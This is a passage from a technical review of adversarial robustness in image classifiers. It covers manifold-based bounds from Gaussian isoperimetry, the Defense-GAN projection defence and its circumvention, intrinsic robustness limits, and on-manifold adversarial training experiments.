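A classifier can respond to an off-manifold direction without becoming more accurate. If the data lie exactly on the manifold, the response can't improve accuracy, because moving each input to the nearest point on the manifold before classifying it removes the response and doesn't change the answer on any data point.

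Tanay and Griffin give an example in which the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in the extra direction. Tilting a linear boundary so that its gradient turns from 9 degrees to 81 degrees towards the low-variance direction changes only 0.2% of the classifier's answers. If that direction counts as off-manifold, the same tilt raises the robustness ratio given by the angle formula from 1.01 to 6.4.

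Those few changed answers could be improvements or new errors. Tanay and Griffin therefore separate two kinds of tilt, measured from the boundary that assigns each input to the class with the nearer average. Some tilt may be necessary to reach the lowest possible error rate, in which case the greater accuracy comes with greater vulnerability. Any further tilt adds vulnerability without improving accuracy. The robustness ratio measures only how strongly the classifier responds, so it can't be used to tell the two kinds apart. That requires evidence about whether small deviations from the manifold help to predict the class.

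A low ratio doesn't prove that a classifier relies on the right features either. Srinivas and colleagues divide the variation in data into a signal, which carries information about the class, and a distractor, which doesn't. In a photograph of a bird, the bird is the signal and the background may be a distractor. Backgrounds vary in real data, so changing one can be an on-manifold change. A classifier that used only the background could therefore have a ratio close to 1 while being no better than guessing. Srinivas and colleagues prove that the gradient of the best possible classifier follows the signal, which is a stricter condition than following the data manifold.

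### Projection as a defence

*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) uses an approximate version of the nearest-point rule as a defence. It trains a GAN on ordinary images. Given an input x, it searches for the latent vector z that minimises ‖g(z) − x‖², taking a fixed number of gradient steps from each of several random starting points. It then passes the best reconstruction to the classifier. The generator is meant to reproduce a real image almost exactly but not an adversarial perturbation.

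On handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, Samangouei and colleagues found the defence consistently effective against the attacks they tried. They also argued that the many gradient steps inside the defence would make it hard for an attacker to calculate useful gradients. Making gradients hard to calculate is weaker protection than a large r_unc, because the adversarial examples may still exist.

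*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined defences that seem robust because they make gradient-based attacks fail, and circumvented seven of nine from one conference. It found two weaknesses in Defense-GAN. The generator's range itself contains inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and the search finds the nearest output to a given input only approximately.

Projection does not correct the classifier's errors on the range. If those errors make r_in small, Theorem 2 guarantees an r_unc of only half that distance. An inexact search weakens the guarantee further. If the search always returns an output at most ε further from the input than the nearest one, and ε is less than r_in, the same proof gives an r_unc of at least (r_in − ε)/2. However, gradient descent from random starting points does not guarantee any such limit on ε.

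*The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017) proposed a very similar projection and found an attack that circumvents it. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes this attack as a search over the generator's manifold for worst-case changes, and reports that it broke Defense-GAN. The attack's developers then added adversarial training to the projection. This training addresses errors on the generator's range, which projection alone can't remove.

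## The most robustness any classifier can have on generated data

Projecting inputs onto the generator's range can raise r_unc to at least half of r_in, but it can't raise r_in. Fawzi and colleagues prove that the data limit r_in for any classifier. The limit follows from the Gaussian prior, the smoothness of the generator and how often the classifier assigns each label.

### How sets grow in a Gaussian space

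We can measure how many latent vectors lie close to a change of label by taking all the vectors with any label other than a given one and adding every vector within a distance t of them. The added vectors are the ones with the given label that lie within t of a vector with a different label. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if the original set has probability Φ(a), the enlarged set has probability at least Φ(a + t), where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a.

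A half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, grows by exactly this minimum. For example, a half-space with probability 50% has a = 0. Enlarging it by 1 raises its probability to 84%, and enlarging it by 2 raises its probability to 98%. Every other set that starts at 50% grows at least as much.

The inequality doesn't include the number of latent coordinates d, but d determines how large a given distance is relative to a typical latent vector, whose length is about √d. A distance of 2 is a fifth of that length when d is 100 and a fiftieth when d is 10,000.

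### The proof of Theorem 1

Fawzi and colleagues' Theorem 1 applies the inequality to each label in turn.

1. Choose a label i, and let a_i be the number for which Φ(a_i) is the combined probability of all the other labels.
2. Enlarge the set of vectors with those other labels by t. Its probability is now at least Φ(a_i + t).
3. The newly added vectors all have label i and lie within t of a different label. Their probability is at least Φ(a_i + t) − Φ(a_i).
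4. A latent step of length t moves the generator's output by at most ω(t), so r_in is at most ω(t) at each of these vectors.
5. No vector has two labels, so the probabilities for the different labels add up.

With η = ω(t), and therefore t = ω⁻¹(η), this gives equation (2) of the paper:

P(r_in ≤ η) ≥ Σ_i [Φ(a_i + ω⁻¹(η)) − Φ(a_i)].

If no label covers more than half of the generated data, a simpler but looser bound also holds, equation (3):

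P(r_in ≤ η) ≥ 1 − √(π/2) · exp(−ω⁻¹(η)²/2).

For two equally common labels and t = 2, equation (2) gives 95% and equation (3) gives 83%. When t is below 0.67, the right side of equation (3) is negative, so the equation gives no information.

The proof doesn't use the true classes, so the theorem applies to a perfect classifier as well as one that guesses. The bound depends on how often the classifier assigns each label. If it gives one label to 99% of the data and another to 1%, equation (2) guarantees that at least 9% of latent vectors are within a distance of 1 of a change of label, compared with at least 68% if the two labels are equally common. The equation gives no guarantee for a classifier that assigns every input the same label.

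### Reproducing a published limit

The limit on r_Z comes from the first three steps and the last, without ω. Fawzi and colleagues report it for ten equally common classes, as the distance that r_Z can't exceed for at least a quarter of the data. The other nine classes have a combined probability of 0.9, so a_i is 1.28, and t has to satisfy

10 × [Φ(1.28 + t) − 0.9] = 0.25.

Φ(1.28 + t) is then 0.925, so 1.28 + t is 1.44 and t is about 0.158. Dividing t by about 10, the average length of a latent vector with 100 coordinates, gives 0.016. This is the published limit for both house numbers and CIFAR-10. The three house-number networks reached about two fifths of it.

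The same calculation shows how the limit falls as the number of equally common classes rises:

| Classes | Limit on r_Z for a quarter of the data | Limit on r_Z for half of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.319 | 0.674 |
| 10 | 0.158 | 0.363 |
| 100 | 0.106 | 0.249 |
| 1,000 | 0.084 | 0.200 |

Increasing the number of classes from 2 to 10 halves the robustness limit for a quarter of the data, but increasing it from 100 to 1,000 lowers the limit by only a fifth.

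### Why only the input-space limit needs smoothness

The isoperimetric inequality holds for any division of the latent space, however irregular. The generator affects r_Z only by determining which label each latent vector gets, so the limit on r_Z doesn't require the generator to be smooth. The limit on r_in does require smoothness, because without it a tiny latent step could produce a large change in the input.

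In the earlier example of two parallel lines, a perfect classifier has an r_Z below 0.674 for half of the data, as the table requires. Its r_in, however, is 2 everywhere. Any latent step from one line to the other moves the output by at least 2, so ω(t) is never below 2 and Theorem 1 gives no information about distances smaller than 2.

If the generator stretches distances by at most a factor L, called its Lipschitz constant, the limits on r_in are L times those in the table. For a real generator, a few unusual latent vectors can make the worst-case L very large, so Fawzi and colleagues allow the limit on stretching to fail for some latent vectors. Suppose at least 35% of latent vectors are within a distance t of a point where the classifier's answer changes, and for at most 10% of latent vectors a step of length t can move the image by more than α. Then at least 25% of the images have an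 r_in of at most α.

With this method they estimated that no classifier could have an r_in above 36% of the average image length for more than three quarters of the house-number images. For CIFAR-10 the limit was 10%. Both limits also apply to r_unc, which is never larger than r_in. The 10% limit can't explain why a CIFAR-10 network fails under changes as small as the 2.3% that DeepFool needed on average.

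These input-space figures are estimates. For each of 100 latent vectors, Fawzi and colleagues used gradient steps to search for the nearby vector whose image differed most. If the search missed the largest change, the estimated limit is too low. But they expect the limit to be loose, because it assumes that the shortest latent step to another label also changes the image as much as possible.

### Flat boundaries and a checkerboard

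Half-spaces grow the least, so a classifier with two labels is most robust in latent space when a flat boundary separates the labels. If the labels are equally likely, half of the latent vectors are within 0.674 of that boundary. For r_in to reach its limit too, the generator must stretch distances as much as ω allows. Since the generator is usually nonlinear, a boundary that is flat in latent space can be strongly curved in input space.

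The limit can be exact only for two classes, although Fawzi and colleagues suggest that it is exact whenever the latent regions are linearly separable. Equality requires every region to be a half-space, and three or more half-spaces can't fill the space without overlapping. Flat boundaries can be a poor choice for ten classes. If ten parallel slabs of equal probability divide the latent space, a quarter of the vectors are within 0.045 of another slab, well below the limit of 0.158.

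Fawzi and colleagues use a checkerboard to show how much robustness a classifier can lose when its labels are badly arranged. They divide the latent space into cubes with sides of length 1 and give neighbouring cubes opposite labels, so each label covers half of the data. A vector is more than η from the other label only if all d of its coordinates are more than η from a whole number. For η up to 0.5, the probability of this is at most (1 − η)^d. With 100 coordinates, at least 63% of vectors are within 0.01 of the other label and more than 99% are within 0.05. With a flat boundary through the origin, only 4% are within 0.05.

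Fawzi and colleagues conclude that robust classifiers should have flat boundaries in latent space and few disconnected regions, but their argument is only about robustness. If the true classes formed a checkerboard, a classifier with one flat boundary would be wrong about half the time.

### Shared perturbations and approximate generators

Theorem 3 extends the argument to two classifiers that disagree on at most a share δ of the generated data. If every label's share plus δ is at most one half, a single perturbation of length at most η changes both classifiers' answers with probability at least

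1 − √(π/2) · exp(−ω⁻¹(η)²/2) − 2δ.

The proof enlarges the set of vectors to which neither classifier assigns label i. Two classifiers with error rates of 2% disagree on at most 4% of the data, so at a latent distance of 2 the guarantee falls from 83% to 75%. Fawzi and colleagues suggest that this explains why adversarial examples often transfer between networks. The theorem shows only that a shared perturbation exists, so an attack on one classifier may find a different perturbation that does not change the other's label.

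Theorem 4 covers real data that the generator only approximates. The approximation error δ is the 1-Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn the generated distribution into the real one. The proof pairs each real image with a generated one, on average δ away. If the classifier labels the two differently, moving from the real image to the generated one already changes the label. Otherwise, the proof continues from the generated image to the nearest image with a different label.

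For ten equally common classes, the average r_Z is at most 0.47, so the average r_unc on real data is at most ω(0.47) + δ, provided ω is concave. The limit is on r_unc because a real image may not be an output of the generator. Since the limit includes the approximation error δ, a generator whose images differ a lot from real ones gives a weak limit even if it is very smooth.

### A separate generator for each class

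Zhang and colleagues object that Theorem 1 requires images of different classes to be close in latent space, whereas real classes may lie on separate surfaces. They use a class-conditional generator, so a step in latent space never changes the true class. They then apply the isoperimetric inequality to the classifier's errors within each class instead of to its boundaries between classes.

The new limit covers only imperfect classifiers, because a perfect classifier has no errors to enlarge. Intrinsic robustness is the highest robustness that any classifier with an error rate of at least α can achieve, where robustness is the share of inputs with no error within a distance ε.

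Zhang and colleagues also replace ω with a local Lipschitz constant. For all but a share δ of latent vectors, a step of length up to r has to move the image by at most L times the length of the step. If the classifier's error rate on a class is α_i, and ε is at most r·L, then the share of that class with an error within ε is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(α_i) + ε/L) − δ.

Suppose the error rate is 5% in every class, ε/L is 1 and δ is negligible. Then at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) + 1) = Φ(−1.645 + 1) ≈ 26% of images have an error nearby, so robust accuracy is at most about 75%. But if all the errors are in one of ten equally common classes, that class has an error rate of 50%. At least 84% of its images then have an error nearby. These are only 8.4% of all images, so the limit rises to about 92%. The 75% limit therefore applies to classifiers with at least 5% error in every class, but not to every classifier with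 5% error overall.

To compare the limit with trained classifiers, Zhang and colleagues trained robust networks on their generated digits and on ImageNet10, their generated images of ten ImageNet classes. They set α to 1.5% for the digits and 15% for ImageNet10, close to the lowest error rates among the robust networks.

| Dataset | ε (l2) | Limit on robust accuracy | Best robust accuracy achieved |
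|---|---|---|---|
| Generated digits | 1 | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Generated digits | 2 | 97.8% | 83.5% |
| Generated digits | 3 | 97.2% | 58.9% |
| ImageNet10 | 1 | 83.5% | 68.5% |
| ImageNet10 | 2 | 81.8% | 49.1% |
| ImageNet10 | 3 | 80.0% | 27.8% |

On ImageNet10 at ε = 2, the best network was more than 30 percentage points below the limit. The limits again assume that errors occur equally in every class. If errors could be concentrated in one or two classes, the limit of 81.8% would rise to nearly 85%, which is almost the accuracy without any attack.

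The estimates of L are also too low. They come from 2,000 random neighbours of each latent vector, and random steps are likely to miss the direction in which the image changes fastest. A larger L would raise the limit further, so this error can't explain the gap.

Separate generators do appear to be smoother. Zhang and colleagues estimated L at 27 for a single generator of all ten digits, but between 7.8 and 10.3 for separate generators of the digits 0 to 4. They conclude that Fawzi and colleagues' theory gives no limit for the single generator when ε is below 3. This is true of simplified forms such as equation (3), but equation (2) still guarantees that about 18% of the images are within a distance of 3 of a change in the classifier's answer.

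### Why intrinsic robustness is an in-distribution quantity

Zhang and colleagues prove that intrinsic robustness equals the best in-distribution robustness, measured as the share of inputs with no error on the data manifold within ε. Intrinsic robustness can't be higher because it is unconstrained, so errors off the manifold also count against it.

For the other direction, given any classifier f, we can construct a classifier h that makes the same errors as f on the data manifold and gives the true answer everywhere else. The two have the same error rate because all the data lie on the manifold. An unconstrained search for h's errors can find only those that f makes on the manifold, so the unconstrained robustness of h equals the in-distribution robustness of f.

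The in-distribution search covers only images of the starting image's class, whereas the unconstrained search can also find an error on an image of another class. The proof therefore needs another condition. It works if the classes are more than ε apart, or if the in-distribution search covers every class.

The factor of 2 in Theorem 2 doesn't appear here, because this result counts only errors, not every change of answer. The classifier h is impossible to build in practice, since it requires the true answer for every input. The equality is still useful, because it makes the in-distribution robustness of any trained network a lower limit on the robustness possible at its error rate. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, this limit was well above the networks' unconstrained robustness.

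### Are adversarial examples inevitable?

*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) distinguishes between results that follow from a classifier's ordinary errors and results that hold for every classifier. On the concentric spheres of Gilmer and colleagues, a network with a 1% error rate must have errors close to most points, but a perfect classifier can have an r_unc of 0.15 everywhere. Adversarial examples are therefore inevitable there only for imperfect classifiers. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) credits *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) with generalising such results to all concentrated distributions, in which slightly enlarging any set of moderate probability makes it cover nearly everything.

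Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a limit that includes perfect classifiers, without using a generator. Their images fill a cube in which every colour value is between 0 and 1. U is the highest probability density of a class, where a uniform spread over the cube has density 1. If the classifier assigns a class at most half of the cube, then the share of that class that it either misclassifies or that has an adversarial example within an l2 distance ε is at least

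1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

(This form, from *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, corrects a misprint.) For a uniform class, the share is over 99% at ε = 1, a small distance in a cube with CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, where opposite corners are 55 apart. But the result is extremely sensitive to U. If the class is uniform over a smaller box with sides of 0.9, U exceeds 10^140, and the formula gives no guarantee until ε is about 10.

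Shafahi and colleagues call the question "ill-posed", since the answer depends on the data, the norm and the allowed perturbation. They also show that high dimension alone isn't enough to make classifiers vulnerable. Replacing every pixel of a digit with a b × b block of identical pixels multiplies the dimension by b², and multiplies both the l2 norm of the images and the best achievable l2 robustness by b. When they enlarged digits to 56 × 56 pixels, which gave them about as many dimensions as CIFAR-10 images, classifiers were still far more robust on the digits. They attribute the difference to the CIFAR-10 images being more complex.

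*Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) avoids assumptions about the data by considering the space of all possible images. Its conclusion holds for any classifier and any p-norm, but nearly all possible images are random noise, so a classifier could be fragile on most of them and still be robust on every photograph.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, asked which data allow a robust classifier. They found that a class has to be localized, meaning that nearly all of its probability lies in a set whose volume shrinks exponentially as the dimension n grows. This is because a robustly classified input must be at least ε from the boundary of its region, and in high dimensions the part of the region that far inside is tiny. Even for a ball of radius 1, which keeps the most volume of any shape its size, the inner part is only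 (1 − ε)^n of the whole. With n = 3,072 and ε = 0.01, that is about 4 parts in 10^14.

Localization alone isn't enough to ensure that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues prove that one exists if the small sets are also far enough apart. This classifier gives each class's label to every point within ε of that class's set. Their result doesn't contradict that of Shafahi and colleagues, whose formula gives no guarantee when U is this large.

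Real images appear to be localized. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* enclosed each class of a dataset of seed photographs in a box aligned with the class's main directions of variation. The average box had the volume of a cube with sides of 0.45 at 32 × 32 pixels and 0.05 at 96 × 96 pixels. Most of the images were altered copies, because each class had only 300 originals and the method needs more images than dimensions. Boxes this small make Shafahi and colleagues' limit meaningless for realistic perturbations. Yet networks became easier to fool as resolution rose, so their vulnerability needs some other explanation.

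It is harder to establish whether the classes are also far enough apart. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) points out that Pal and colleagues' theorem gives no way to check this on real data or to find the sets the robust classifier needs.

Separated classes also weaken Fawzi and colleagues' input-space limit. *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?* (Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues, 2022) uses the isoperimetric inequality to prove a minimum on how much a generator must stretch distances to produce nearly separate clusters. For two equal, round Gaussian clusters with standard deviation 1 and centres a distance D apart, the generator's Lipschitz constant L must be at least exp(D²/8). At D = 6 this is 90, so the limit on r_in for half of the data is at least 0.674 × 90, or about 61, whereas a flat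 boundary midway between the clusters is only about 3 from a typical point.

Fawzi and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. Their theorem also applies to human vision, so if people are robust to small changes, natural images can't come from a generator that is both very smooth and very high-dimensional. They saw no contradiction at 100 latent dimensions, because the limits on robustness are still large at that size. Zhang and colleagues go further and conclude that such inevitability results don't apply to real image distributions, but their experiments support only the narrower claim that the known limits don't explain why current networks are vulnerable on two generated datasets.

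Estimates from real images agree with that narrower claim. Prescott and colleagues searched for half-spaces that contain a set share of the images and grow as little as possible when every colour value can change by up to ε. Treating such a half-space as a classifier's error region gives an estimated lower bound on intrinsic robustness. For CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity distance of 8/255, they obtained more than 93%, compared with about 82% from an earlier method. The best model on the public leaderboard reaches 75.28%. The comparison isn't exact, because the estimate assumes a classifier that is correct everywhere outside the half-space, and no known training method produces one.

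More recent work looks for limits for a given dataset. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) describes methods based on optimal transport, which matches up points of different classes, and on conflict hypergraphs, which record groups of points that no classifier can label all correctly under attack. These methods give a lower bound on the error of every classifier without assuming a generator or a smooth density.

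*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) studies how far robust training moves a two-class boundary from that of the most accurate classifier. If the classifier can take any shape, the boundary moves by at most an amount proportional to ε or √ε, depending on how regular the most accurate boundary is. In principle, then, robustness to small changes needn't reduce geometric accuracy much. Neither this result nor Pal and colleagues' existence theorem guarantees that a practical training method can find such a classifier. Other researchers have proved that finding one is computationally hard for some problems.

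## Gaps measured in trained classifiers

The limits on r_in and r_Z hold for every classifier, but they don't determine how far apart the three measures are in a trained network. In 2018, Fawzi and colleagues measured all three on six image classifiers.

### Six networks from 2018

The generator for each dataset was a DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, and all the distances come from DeepFool. The house-number classifiers were a LeNet with two convolutional layers and two far deeper residual networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-101. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were a VGG-type network with 11 convolutional layers and two Wide ResNets, one of them adversarially trained with PGD.

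The tables give 25th-percentile distances as percentages of the average length of a latent vector (for r_Z) or of an image (for r_in and r_unc). The quotients in the last column are calculated from the two columns before them and do not appear in the paper.

| House numbers (SVHN) | Error rate | r_Z | r_in | r_unc | r_in / r_unc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 11% | 0.61% | 3.3% | 0.39% | 8.5 |
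| ResNet-18 | 4.8% | 0.61% | 3.1% | 1.1% | 2.8 |
| ResNet-101 | 4.2% | 0.66% | 3.1% | 1.4% | 2.2 |
| Limit for any classifier | – | 1.6% | 36% | 36% | – |

| CIFAR-10 | Error rate | r_Z | r_in | r_unc | r_in / r_unc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 5.5% | 0.25% | 0.48% | 0.023% | 21 |
| Wide ResNet | 3.9% | 0.30% | 0.59% | 0.020% | 30 |
| Wide ResNet, adversarially trained | 16.0% | 0.36% | 0.83% | 0.20% | 4 |
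| Limit for any classifier | – | 1.6% | 10% | 10% | – |

Dividing a percentile of r_in by the same percentile of r_unc can give a number far from the typical image's robustness ratio. Suppose one image has an r_unc of 1 and an r_in of 40, and three others each have an r_unc of 4 and an r_in of 8. The robustness ratio is 40 for the first image and 2 for the other three. If the lowest of four values counts as the 25th percentile, the 25th percentiles are 1 for r_unc and 8 for r_in, so their quotient is 8.

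Even allowing for rounding, all six quotients exceed 2, the threshold for off-manifold sensitivity if the distances are accurate.

The chance baselines for the quotients are 11 for house numbers and 5.5 for CIFAR-10. The quotients for all three house-number networks and the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network are below their baselines. Those for the two ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are about 4 and 5 times the baseline.

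The angle formula turns each quotient into the share of the squared gradient that points along the data:

| Classifier | Share along the data | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 13% | 0.8% |
| ResNet-101 | 20% | 0.8% |
| VGG | 0.23% | 3.3% |
| Wide ResNet | 0.11% | 3.3% |
| Wide ResNet, adversarially trained | 5.8% | 3.3% |

These shares are rough, because the calculation treats each quotient as the ratio at a single image and assumes that the boundaries are flat. ResNet-101's gradient is mostly off-manifold, but its share along the data is still about 25 times what chance would give. The ordinary Wide ResNet's share is less than a twentieth of what chance would give, so it appears to respond unusually weakly to the directions in which generated images vary. Fawzi and colleagues did not test an untrained network, which would have helped show how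 much of this comes from training.

### How far to trust the CIFAR-10 figures

The CIFAR-10 ratios are large because r_unc is unusually small. For the ordinary Wide ResNet, it is 0.02% of the average image length. A change of that size, spread evenly over an image, moves each colour value by at most about a twentieth of the smallest step an 8-bit file can store. DeepFool's original test on a CIFAR-10 network gave an average of 2.3%, about a hundred times as much.

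Part of the difference is that a lower quartile is smaller than an average. The images may matter too, since one set was real and the other came from a DCGAN. Many generated images may lie near a decision boundary, and the r_in values support this: for a quarter of the images, the VGG network assigned a different class to another generated image less than 0.5% of the image length away, and two images that close look practically the same. An error that scaled r_in and r_unc equally would not change their ratio, but anything that shortened only r_unc would inflate it. The ratios of 21 and 30 are therefore weaker evidence than their size suggests.

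### Which measure moves

Fawzi and colleagues noticed that the gap on house numbers shrinks as the classifier becomes more complex, with the ratio approaching 2, and linked this to the more complicated nearest-point classifiers of Theorem 2. But ordinary training doesn't apply the nearest-point rule, and in the CIFAR-10 table the more accurate of the two ordinary networks, the Wide ResNet, has the larger ratio, 30 compared with 21 for the VGG network.

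In both tables, almost all the variation in the ratio comes from r_unc. Among the house-number networks, r_unc varies by a factor of 3.6, while r_in varies by 6% and r_Z by 8%. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained Wide ResNet has ten times the r_unc of the ordinary one, but only 1.4 times its r_in and 1.2 times its r_Z. In the later tests on faces and ImageNet, networks with much greater unconstrained robustness also had almost the same latent-space robustness as others.

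The small spread in r_Z is less surprising because all the networks in a table share a generator. If the networks label most of the generator's outputs the same way, their boundaries in latent space mostly coincide.

r_Z doesn't follow accuracy closely in these tables. LeNet makes more than twice as many errors as ResNet-101 but has nearly the same r_Z, and the adversarially trained network has both the highest error rate and the highest r_Z on CIFAR-10. r_Z doesn't penalise a network for giving a wrong answer consistently, and Fawzi and colleagues measured errors on real images but distances on generated ones.

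### Networks trained to be robust

Only one of those six networks had any robust training. Zhang and colleagues compared in-distribution and unconstrained robustness in only robustly trained networks. They used their generated digits and ImageNet10, which they had reduced from 128 × 128 to 32 × 32 pixels. They trained and tested the networks on outputs of the same class-conditional generators, so the range of the generators matched the data exactly.

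Zhang and colleagues used three training methods. The first was adversarial training with PGD. The second, TRADES, penalizes disagreement between the network's outputs on an image and on a perturbed copy. The third trains the network to have a large certified radius, and they applied it only to the digits because it did not scale well to ImageNet10. They tested each network after every five passes through the training data, using PGD for unconstrained changes and their latent search for in-distribution ones.

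The unconstrained results fell steeply as the l2 budget grew:

| Dataset and training | No attack | Budget 1 | Budget 2 | Budget 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, certified | 88.3% | 74.0% | 51.1% | 23.5% |
| Digits, PGD | 97.2% | 93.1% | 83.5% | 58.9% |
| Digits, TRADES | 98.3% | 94.8% | 81.8% | 57.7% |
| ImageNet10, PGD | 82.1% | 67.8% | 47.1% | 23.4% |
| ImageNet10, TRADES | 83.4% | 68.5% | 49.1% | 27.8% |

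In-distribution accuracy was much higher at every budget and came closer to the theoretical limit, especially on ImageNet10. The gap persisted throughout training and with every method, so training against unconstrained changes did not remove it.

Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy at a fixed budget, which gives a gap in percentage points instead of a ratio of distances. An image that fails the unconstrained test at budget 3 but passes the in-distribution one has an r_in above 3 and an r_unc of at most 3, so its ratio could be barely above 1. Comparing two budgets is more informative. If no image had a ratio above 2, every ImageNet10 image that the TRADES network gets wrong under unconstrained changes of length 1 would also have an in-distribution error within 2. In-distribution accuracy at budget 2 would then be at most 68.5%. A higher value would therefore prove that some ratios exceed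 2. Zhang and colleagues plot the in-distribution results as curves and give no table of values.

Missed errors inflate both kinds of accuracy, but probably the in-distribution kind more, because the latent search is harder.

### At right angles to the data

Stutz and colleagues examined where ordinary adversarial examples lie rather than how far away they are. They used synthetic images of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. A program shifts, shears, scales and rotates each letter, so six numbers describe every way a letter in a given font can vary. They attacked small convolutional networks with PGD, letting each pixel change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. For each of 4,377 adversarial examples, they searched over the six numbers for the nearest valid letter, which was almost always the original one.

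No formula was available for the manifold of EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, so it was approximated by the flat surface through each image and its 50 nearest neighbours. The perturbations were again nearly perpendicular to this surface. The result also held for an l2 attack.

A random perturbation would also be at nearly a right angle to the data. In images of 784 pixels, the part of it perpendicular to the 6-dimensional manifold of letters would have about 99.6% of its full length, and the part perpendicular to the 50-dimensional surface for handwriting would have about 97%. These results show that ordinary adversarial perturbations don't mainly follow the data, but not that the networks favour off-manifold directions more than a network with no alignment to the data would.

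### More data, fewer on-manifold errors

The same team also varied the amount of training data, from 250 to 40,000 images, and trained five networks at each size. They attacked every network with ordinary PGD and with a latent search that could change each latent coordinate by up to 0.3. For handwriting, clothing and faces, they ran the latent search through learned class-conditional generators. The resulting changes often had a visible meaning, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover.

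As the training set grew, the test error and the success rate of the latent attack fell together. The link was close for the letters and EMNIST but weaker for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, where Stutz and colleagues thought the generated errors did not resemble real ones closely enough. They counted only attacks on images that the network had classified correctly, so the link doesn't come simply from counting the same mistakes twice.

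The success rate of the ordinary attack barely changed with test error, except in adversarially trained networks. By this measure, more data made on-manifold errors harder to find but left off-manifold errors about as easy, so the gap widened as accuracy improved.

However, in networks without convolutional layers, the ordinary attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time at every training-set size, so the success rate could not have shown a modest rise in r_unc. For faces, Stutz and colleagues also compared the average size of the perturbations and reached the same conclusion, which makes it less likely that the near-100% success rate explains the result. They found the same pattern with two l2 attacks and two larger types of network. The pattern was less pronounced for adversarial examples made on one network and tested on another, because few of those attacks succeeded.

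### Training along the data

If errors on the manifold are ordinary mistakes that a test set happens to miss, training on them should improve accuracy. Stutz and colleagues tested this with on-manifold adversarial training. At each step, they searched for the latent change that most increased the network's loss and trained on the resulting image.

On the letters, where Stutz and colleagues knew the manifold, test error fell significantly, especially when there were few training images. The benefit remained when they used a learned generator of letters. On EMNIST, learned generators gave a smaller but still significant gain, which largely disappeared on clothing and faces, where the generators modelled the data less well. When the generator was replaced with worst-case shifts, shears, scalings and rotations, accuracy improved on both handwriting and clothing, and by more than with random transformations.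 The weak results therefore seem to come from the generators rather than from training along the data manifold.

The method also depends on class-conditional generators, because a latent change that alters the true class makes the training label wrong. With a single generator for all classes, accuracy was slightly worse than after ordinary training, even though the team lowered the limit on each coordinate of the latent change from 0.3 to 0.1.

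None of this protected the networks against ordinary attacks. Adversarial training on ordinary perturbations did, but on the letters it needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much data to reach the same accuracy. Combining the two methods improved accuracy but somewhat reduced ordinary robustness.

### Photographs with a known manifold

Letters and clothing have little texture, and photographs have no known manifold. In *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020) addressed both problems by replacing photographs with similar generated images. They trained StyleGAN, an image generator, on 69,480 ImageNet photographs from ten broad classes. For each photograph, including 7,200 kept for testing, they then searched for the latent vector whose output looked most like it and used that output instead. Every image in the resulting dataset, OM-ImageNet, is therefore in the generator's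 range.

The table covers ResNet-50 classifiers trained against pixel changes of up to 4/255, latent changes of up to 0.02 per coordinate, or both. It shows their accuracy on the test images without an attack, under 50 steps of PGD in pixel space, and under 50 steps in latent space.

| Training | No attack | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Against pixel changes | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% |
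| Against latent changes, one step | 80.8% | 0.0% | 20.2% |
| Against latent changes, five steps | 78.1% | 0.3% | 27.5% |
| Against both | 78.0% | 37.9% | 20.5% |

Training against one attack did little to protect against the other. Pixel training raised accuracy under the latent attack by about 7 percentage points, while latent training left accuracy under the pixel attack near zero. Training against both kept nearly all of the protection against pixel changes and about three quarters of that against latent ones. Latent training also raised ordinary accuracy, as it had for Stutz and colleagues.

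The network trained against five-step latent changes kept 21.7% accuracy under a single gradient step but 0.3% under 50 steps of PGD, so testing with only the weaker attack would have overstated its robustness.

The ordinary network failed almost completely in both spaces, while Zhang and colleagues found high in-distribution robustness. These results can both be true, because the latent attack limits the latent change, not the distance in pixels, so r_in could be large for images whose r_Z is small. Zhang and colleagues also tested only networks with robust training. Some of the latent changes may also have altered the true class, because StyleGAN had learned all ten classes together.

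The separation also appeared on the original photographs, which are probably outside the generator's range. The two networks trained only against latent changes were 73.9% and 79.2% accurate on these photographs without an attack, but both were below 0.4% under the pixel attack. Training against pixel changes gave 37.3% accuracy under that attack, and training against both kinds of change gave 34.6%.

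Combined training also improved accuracy under attacks that were not used to train any of the networks. On OM-ImageNet, accuracy under simulated fog rose from 19.8% with pixel training to 31.8% with combined training, and accuracy under an l2 attack rose from 42.0% to 51.4%. Latent training alone reached 22.4% under fog, slightly more than pixel training, but only 5.9% under the l2 attack. Robustness along the data manifold plausibly helps against fog because fog changes a whole scene coherently.

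Lin and colleagues also combined latent training with TRADES. Accuracy under the latent attack rose from 8.9% to 26.8%, while accuracy under the pixel attack fell from 46.1% to 42.6%.

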